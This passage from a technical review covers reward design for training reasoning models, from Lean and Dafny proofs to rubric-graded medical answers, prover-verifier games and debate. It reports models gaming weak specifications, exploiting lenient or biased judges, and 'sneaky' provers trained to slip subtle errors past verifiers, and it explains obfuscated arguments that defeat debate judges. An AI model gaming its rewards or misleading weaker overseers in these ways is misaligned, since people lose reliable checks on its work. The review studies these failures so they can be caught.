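    p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The statement now requires only a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof uses p = 0. Since 0 is not greater than any natural number, the condition is never met, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. The proof needs no facts about primes. The kernel correctly accepts it, and the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious, so only someone who reads the statement can find the mistake.

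A definition can go wrong in the same way. If the author defined "prime" as "odd", even the first formula would be easy to prove. In FATE-X, 38% of the problems need definitions that Mathlib lacks, an average of 2.4 each, and any of these definitions could change a problem's meaning. Jiang and colleagues had reviewers check the formal problems, and compared each submission's text with the original in case a model had altered the theorem.

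For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matches the one already in Mathlib. This check works well for a famous theorem, but a new result may have no trusted statement to compare with, and writing one can be hard even for experts. Tan recounts that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a result in advanced mathematics, a team of mathematicians took a month just to translate the statement of the key theorem.

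AI does not remove this work. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct formalized a cryptography paper. People had to compare the definitions and theorem statements with the paper by hand, and preparing them became the main human bottleneck. Claude's versions worked but were hard to read, so the team spent most of its time making them clear enough to audit.

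### Proofs about software

The same method can prove properties of programs. Unlike unit tests, a proof can cover every input its statement allows. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years and fixed some of them before completing the proof.

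According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are roughly 2 to the power of 512 million such inputs, too many to test them all.

This is a strong guarantee against some common security flaws, but it does not show that the libraries do what they are meant to do. A program that prints 19 whatever Mia buys never crashes, but it can give the wrong answer. The proofs are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they do not cover faults in real hardware or differences between the model and a real machine. They also do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach.

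A model trained on such proofs can exploit a weak specification, just as it can exploit weak unit tests. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with formal specifications and an automatic checker. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from satisfying weak specifications without solving the intended problem. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output be larger than the next, a useless program that always returns an empty list has a valid proof. After removing weak tasks, Tan trained a model that could also revise its work in response to the checker's messages. Its share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but more meaningful gain.

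Gaps in coverage also matter in deployed systems. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a cryptographic system that had been formally verified in Lean. The proofs established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. The description "formally verified" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which properties were proved for which parts.

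Even so, formalizing a program can be useful before anyone proves it correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize part of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, because formalizing code forces its author to spell out assumptions. But they argue that such a run does not show that the remaining code is correct, and that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty shifts to choosing the right specification and model. They work for a verification company with a commercial interest in this view, but Succinct's experience supports it.

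### Translating everyday logic

Ordinary reasoning usually starts from sentences, and a checker needs formulas. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, tried to bridge this gap with logic problems in plain English. Each problem gives some facts and rules, then asks if a statement is true, false or unknown. If Γ stands for the translated facts and rules and P for the translated statement, the right answer is

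- true if P follows from Γ
- false if "not P" follows from Γ
- unknown if neither follows

One problem asks whether a man named Elian has bad taste. Elian appreciates culture, so one rule implies that he travels extensively and another implies that he is experienced. Because he is experienced, he cannot both lack refinement and be sophisticated. He is sophisticated, so he does not lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, so he has good taste. He cannot have both good and bad taste, so the statement that he has bad taste is false. In Lean, each of these conclusions is a separate step that the kernel can check.

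For every problem, the model writes one argument that P is true, one that P is false and one that the answer is unknown. The first two can include Lean proofs. Training then gives each token the usual GRPO advantage for the whole response, plus an advantage for the argument that contains the token. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, in percent, on six sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
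|---|---|
| Original problem, no further training | 80.7 |
| Translated problem, no further training | 90.0 |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.9 |
| Translated, trained with answer and format rewards | 92.7 |
| Translated, with separate rewards for each argument | 93.7 |
| The same, with up to three repairs of failed proofs | 96.5 |

Translating the problem, before any training, produced the largest single gain. Random rewards did almost as well as rewards for right answers, as in the earlier experiments with Qwen models. Separate rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments added only about one point, but swapping them reduced accuracy to 72.8%.

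These scores come from problems that suit the method. Chen and colleagues used AI tools to translate the problems into Lean, and kept a problem only if its translation passed Lean's checks. When the answer was true or false, they also required an accepted proof of that answer. We can therefore learn little from the results about how the method would handle sentences that are hard to translate.

The researchers acknowledge that a checked proof does not show that the translation is faithful. Suppose the problem is "Ana plays the piano or the violin. She plays the piano. Does she play the violin?" If "or" allows both, the answer is unknown. If it means one but not the other, the answer is no. Lean will accept a proof of "no" when the translation uses the second meaning, but it cannot check whether the speaker intended that meaning.

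Error messages from Lean can help make a translation well-formed, but it may still not match the English. Over several rounds of repair, the share of translations that Lean accepted as well-formed rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, while successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. A proof may fail because the statement does not follow from the premises or because the model missed a proof. Lean therefore cannot confirm an answer of "unknown", and those answers depend on labels from the dataset or another model.

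Other reasoning does not fit the three labels. "Most people with this rash have an infection, so this patient probably has one" can be a good argument, but its premise does not prove that the patient is infected. If the translation leaves out "probably", the correct label is "unknown", even though a doctor might have good reason to start treatment.

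## Rubrics in medicine and science: rewards without a single right answer

A proof checker such as Lean can't verify a diagnosis, and two good doctors may give different advice about treating the same rash. Since 2025, researchers have used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, to train models on tasks without an answer key. A judge model marks each answer against the criteria, a program combines the marks into one score, and GRPO uses that score as it would a reward for a right answer.

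### From criteria to a score

Suppose a woman writes that one side of her father's face has suddenly dropped and his speech is slurred, and asks what to do. A rubric for the response could have these five criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to call emergency services at once | 10 |
| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | 5 |
| Explains that these may be signs of a stroke | 3 |
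| Tells her not to give him food or drink | 2 |
| Recommends giving him aspirin | −5 |

The last criterion is negative because some strokes are caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse. For each criterion k, the judge sets gₖ to 1 if the response does what the criterion describes and to 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then compute

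R = ( Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ) / Σ |wₖ|

where wₖ is the number of points, Σ₊ adds up the positive criteria and Σ₋ the negative ones. A response that doesn't recommend aspirin therefore earns 5 of the 25 points.

| Response | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short: call emergency services, this may be a stroke | 10 + 3 + 5 = 18 | 72% |
| Long: meets all four positive criteria but recommends aspirin | 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 20 | 80% |
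| Refuses to give medical advice | 5 | 20% |

The long response scores highest despite its dangerous advice, because the extra content adds more points than the penalty removes. The benchmark HealthBench instead subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive points alone, which gives 65%, 75% and 0%. For any one question, each formula's score is a linear function of the other's, so GRPO computes the same advantages under both. A penalty of more than 7 points would put the short response first.

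The judge receives the question, the response and the criteria. It can score any reasoning shown in the response, but it doesn't test whether the model used that reasoning. The rubric rewards described here also don't separately score a reasoning trace written before the response.

### HealthBench and *Rubrics as Rewards*

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, roughly ten per conversation. Its makers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The survey also reports that frontier models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

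*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models, whereas HealthBench was designed to test them. Physicians' time is expensive, so the team had OpenAI models write the rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric gives credit for calculating the full dose of 780 units, for recommending only about 150 in the first four hours, and for explaining why. A rubric can therefore require a response to show its steps.

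The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a program computed the weighted share of criteria met. In the other, which worked better overall, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. In relative terms, this second version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on the science questions of GPQA Diamond than a model trained on a judge's rating without a rubric.

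A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
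| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for most of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four points. Rubrics written by models did as well as those written by physicians, but only when the models had a reference answer. In another test, leaving out the negative criteria did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a rubric should penalize.

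GPT-4o-mini served as the judge both in training and in the main evaluation, so some of the gain on HealthBench could come from responses that score higher with this judge without being better. GPQA Diamond doesn't have this problem because its questions are multiple choice, but the gain there is much smaller.

### A judge that credits what is absent

Mahmoud's team, which included some of the same researchers, tested how far a model can exploit its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses by the same criteria, but training did not use its grades. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B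 agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and computed

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge gives 20 new credits of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Questions | GPT-4o-mini, start to end | GPT-OSS-120B, range during training |
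|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. By the end, the whole panel considered most of the newly credited criteria unmet. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together and the exploitation rate didn't trend upward. Making the trained model larger didn't help, since versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini to about the same extent.

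Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses different criteria and a different grader. The model scored 21.4% before training. With the weak judge, it reached 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%, while with the strong judge it ended at 31.6%.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of the criterion. For example, a criterion might require the response to say both that the father may be having a stroke and that treatment must start quickly, and the judge would accept a response that said only one of these. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something missing from the response, and in 29% it accepted a related but different or vaguer statement. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly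 the same.

On a separate set of responses that medical and science experts had marked, the panel's judges matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be the panel's mistakes. All three panel judges were far more capable than the model they graded, an advantage developers lose when they train their best model.

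To show that a judge's bias can cause this kind of failure, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one, much as Anthropic had planted hints. They trained Qwen3-4B on

reward = (ordinary judge's score) + 0.5b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

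The model started exploiting the bonus for self-praise after about 460 steps, but took only 68 to start exploiting one for phrases of blessing. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each feature appeared in good responses early in training. Self-praise was less common in good responses than in bad ones, so the ordinary score initially discouraged it. Two of their eight combinations of bonus and dataset led to no exploitation, perhaps because the model almost never produced the feature by chance.

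### A rubric that omits what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's responses before and after training with the strong judge. The three panel judges preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the responses from before training on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

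| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The researchers point to the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list what a good response should mention but not every way a response can be wrong or misleading. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its responses became almost three times as long.

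The judges' instructions may have made the decline look larger. The judges had to count false claims and rank a short, fully accurate response above a longer one with several errors. As responses met more of the inclusion criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the judges were partly penalizing length. Still, a patient who reads more false claims is worse off, even if there are also more true ones.

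A stronger judge reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical responses fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the ratings fell by 1.65 and 0.31. So a better judge largely fixes the first failure, where the judge gives credit for content that is absent, but fixing the second requires a better rubric.

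HealthBench offers some support for this. Its physicians put 22.5% of the weight on correctness and things to avoid, and on its questions the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But the questions differ too, and nobody has yet isolated the cause by training models on the same questions with more and less balanced rubrics.

### Remedies and their measured effects

A fixed rubric lets a model earn the same points with the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. The judge scores all responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader.

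| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score (%) | Average, steps 400 to 600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

HealthBench-Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and ResearchQA tests explanations of research. Dropout of rubric criteria hardly changed the best scores but slowed the decline that followed. The decline was still large on ResearchQA, where scores fell 16.4 points from their peak with dropout and 21.5 without. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

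Dropout works less well if several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which improved the scores further. Another approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's responses, averaged 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard. This was worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the approach concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

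The researchers ran each condition only once. They also measured quality with rubrics, so their results provide little evidence about faults that no rubric covers. Dropout cannot add a criterion that is missing from a rubric.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check as many criteria as possible. For example, a model extracts a date from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge model handles only the criteria that a program can't check. The researchers also mark some criteria as essential, and a response that fails any of these gets a reward of 0. If avoiding aspirin were essential in the stroke example, the long response would drop from 80% to 0 and the short one would score higher.

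They tested the method on questions about images, such as charts and geometry diagrams, not on medical advice. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, it scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. The rubric covers the whole response, including any steps shown.

In a separate test, the researchers gave their grading model responses written to fool it. It wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time with the program and 21.2% without it. For responses that worked through the problem but never gave a final answer, the rates were 11.5% and 15.1%. The program reduces these errors, but responses can still fool the model that extracts the values.

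Developers can also stop training before the damage grows, if they can tell when that is. Mahmoud's team found a signal that needs no panel. They have the model write responses with the criteria in its instructions, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without them:

Δ = average per token of [ ln π(o | x) − ln π(o | x, C) ]

Here o is the response, x the question and C the list of criteria. Δ is usually negative and approaches 0 as the model learns to write as if it had seen the criteria. The correlations between Δ and the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

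In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 75% when its instructions included the medical criteria, compared with 25% when they didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the model's score above 38% when it answered without the criteria. The model can therefore already produce much of what the rubrics reward if someone tells it what to include.

A rubric can include criteria that penalize known faults, but people have to write them, and those that models wrote for *Rubrics as Rewards* had no measurable effect. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalize false steps an answer check would miss, so a rubric can also help where an answer key exists.

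### Scoring a trace by a reference answer

Other methods do without a judge and score the trace directly. They take a question with a reference answer, have the model write a trace, and measure how probable the trace makes that answer. For a reference answer with tokens y₁*, …, y_T*, let

cᵢ = π(yᵢ* | x, z, y₁*, …, yᵢ₋₁*)

be the probability that the model gives to token i after the question x, the trace z and the earlier tokens of the answer. The reward combines these probabilities into one number. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, show that the way of combining them matters a great deal.

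Suppose the reference answer is "Call an ambulance now", with one token per word. Without a trace, the model gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other three words 0.9. Trace A raises the probability of "ambulance" to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Trace B raises the probability of each of the other three words to 0.99 and leaves "ambulance" at 0.1. The table shows how much each trace adds to the score.

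| Trace | Average | Geometric mean | Weighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, helps with the hard word | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| B, helps with the easy words | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

In the last column, each word's weight is −ln of its probability without a trace, so the words hardest to predict count most. With a simple average, the nearly useless trace B gets about two-thirds of A's reward. RLPR, an earlier method, uses this average, and in the researchers' tests its traces soon became short and repetitive. The researchers' own approach, Native Reasoning Training, includes versions with the geometric mean and with weights, and in both the traces stayed long and varied.

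Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 200,000 general questions with reference answers, averaged 56.2 on nine benchmarks with the weighted version, 50.8 with RLPR and 46.0 with ordinary training on the answers. On GSM8K, the scores were 76.0, 65.0 and 29.0. These gains are large, but most of the benchmarks have definite answers, so the results don't show how well the method works on the open-ended tasks it was developed for.

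The method assumes that the reference answer is good and that traces that make it more probable contain better reasoning. The second assumption can fail, as it does for outcome rewards, because a trace whose errors cancel can make the reference answer as probable as a sound trace would. The reward still favors traces that the model uses, because it counts only the improvement over having no trace. Anwar and colleagues proposed a similar reward, but theirs measures how well a trace predicts the model's own output instead of a reference answer.

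A reference answer is also only one way of saying something. A trace that leads to equally good advice in different words may earn little. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to correct this with a small bonus for different answers. Let r* be the average token probability of the reference answer after the trace, r that of the model's own answer, and Δr the amount by which r* exceeds r, or 0 if it doesn't. Then

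reward = 0.99 r* + 0.01 Δr if Δr ≤ r*/10, and 0.99 r* otherwise

If r* is 0.80 and r is 0.75, Δr is 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.08, so the trace gets the bonus. If r is 0.60, Δr is 0.20, so the trace gets no bonus. The bonus is tiny, but it can matter when the traces in a GRPO group have nearly equal rewards. Giving it assumes that an answer almost as probable as the reference is also right, and the reward doesn't check this.

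With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL scored 1.3 points higher than RLPR on average across six reasoning benchmarks and 9.5 points higher across seven others, mostly in logic and coding. On WritingBench, the only writing test, DARL scored 70.9 and RLPR scored 67.5. Alibaba's standard chat version of the same model scored 80.7, so the bonus only partly fixed a weakness that ordinary chat training handles better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reference answers. For medical advice, experts would still have to write or approve those answers.

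## Prover-verifier games and debate: judges weaker than the model

Rubric rewards depend on a capable judge, but developers training their strongest model have no better model to use as the judge. If the task also has no answer key, the training score has to come from a person or a model that could not have solved the task alone. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In a prover-verifier game, a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In a debate, a second model tries to show the judge what is wrong with an answer.

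### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding only right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and, late in training, became largely unintelligible. The team gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), these judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

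The game has a large model, the prover, and a verifier that took about a thousandth as much computation to pretrain. They train in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of both.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigns it a role. In the helpful role it should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role wrong solutions that convince it.
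3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Let V′ be how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for its group. The prover's reward is

R = c · h · V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

where c is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A right solution to the pencil problem with V′ = 2 earns 2 in the helpful role and −2 in the sneaky role. A wrong one with V′ = 1 earns −1 and 1. Any solution with a below-average score gets −1 even if it is right, so the helpful prover has to be convincing as well as correct.

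Kirchner and colleagues wanted the game to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts the solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. They proved that the game has both properties at equilibrium, when the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. But the proof assumes that provers can follow any strategy, and training real models may not reach such an equilibrium.

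The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover wrote 5 × 9 = 36, an error that checking the arithmetic would catch. In round 3 it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Checking the arithmetic would not catch this mistake, because the calculations were correct.

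The verifier also became harder to fool. After the first round, newly trained sneaky provers failed to fool a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

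### What the game did for human readers

Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged solutions from the model before reinforcement learning, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. The evidence for this is fairly strong, with almost 16,000 judgments by about 70 people. A pilot study also found that people missed more of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

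Readability cost accuracy. The helpful prover achieved only half the improvement that came from rewarding right answers alone.

Both training phases also used an answer key, to label solutions as right or wrong for the verifier and to set c in the prover's reward. The game therefore shows how to make solutions easier to check, but not how to train without a key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way will also write clearly on tasks without an answer key, though they tested only one set of easy problems.

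They also suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting one model solve the problem freely and having a second rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). The second model, their "translator", must keep the solver's answer while convincing the verifier. The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems.

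| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver, trained on right answers | 57.0 |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9 |
| Single prover, trained much as in the original game | 22.3 |

The translator kept almost all of the accuracy, and its solutions became shorter and better structured. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the solutions more easily. The single prover may also have done badly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first.

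With a translator, developers can leave the solver's trace alone, as OpenAI recommends for monitoring. But the translator only has to match the solver's answer, so a reader can check whether the translator's argument supports that answer, but not whether the solver used that argument.

### Following a debate to one checkable claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue before a human judge. Each model states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, so one model's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hoped the judge could settle the whole question by following only the step in dispute.

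One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She must split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to seven. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
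| 8 to 15 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge works out that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put her false count in a different half, but some half must contain one, and Bob can choose that half. Forty splits are enough to narrow a trillion numbers to one, and the judge still only adds small sets of counts and tests one number.

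Debates about software could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical reviewer who says that a function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

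### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues compared debate with standard classes of problems in computer science. Without help, a judge limited to quick calculations can solve problems in the class P. If one model supplies a solution with evidence, the judge can check answers to problems in NP, such as whether a large number has a factor in a given range. With debate, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

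In symbols, the first debater wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₁), there is a further statement x₂, and so on, after which the judge H accepts the claim about the question q. The later paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proved that the number of places in the transcript the judge needs to look at grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

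The result holds only if both debaters play perfectly, which can require unlimited computation, and the judge decides the last claim correctly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy. For real debates, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test. In their small experiment, two programs competed to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

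### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles and found a serious weakness. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a few false steps, without knowing which steps are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the error either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Each further split raises the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard.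 But they built similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, and could not distinguish them from honest ones.

Suppose a 1,000-step argument contains one false step. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees ten true steps, just as in a sound argument. Writing out every step for inspection would help, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be too long for any model to produce.

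Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice's argument is false but neither of them can locate the false step, Bob can give probabilities that she cannot improve on, and on average her argument fails. Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice to do this.

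An honest prover can win under these rules only if she has a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If a proof has 1,000 independent steps that all have to be true, and Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the proof has only a 37% chance of being right. Alice would struggle to show that any one of his estimates is too low. A claim supported by many independent pieces of evidence is much more stable, because it survives doubts about a few of them.

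The rules therefore reject some true claims to keep out false ones. This is sensible for safety, but it excludes many long chains of reasoning like those in proofs. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In experiments before 2026, debate often helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, but it helped less when the judge had all the information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the second situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate version, a copy of the strong model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with the solution and why.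 The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which weights right and wrong solutions equally.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

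The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairings also had the most capable models.

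Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although the theory of debate depends on successive replies to narrow the dispute. The experiment supports showing the judge one good criticism, but gives little evidence that longer debates help.

Results with people may not carry over to models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people judge questions about scientific and technological discoveries in five experiments with 507 participants. In more than 40 experiments with weaker models as judges, most settings showed no comparable gain, and results ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy.

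### Training against a critic

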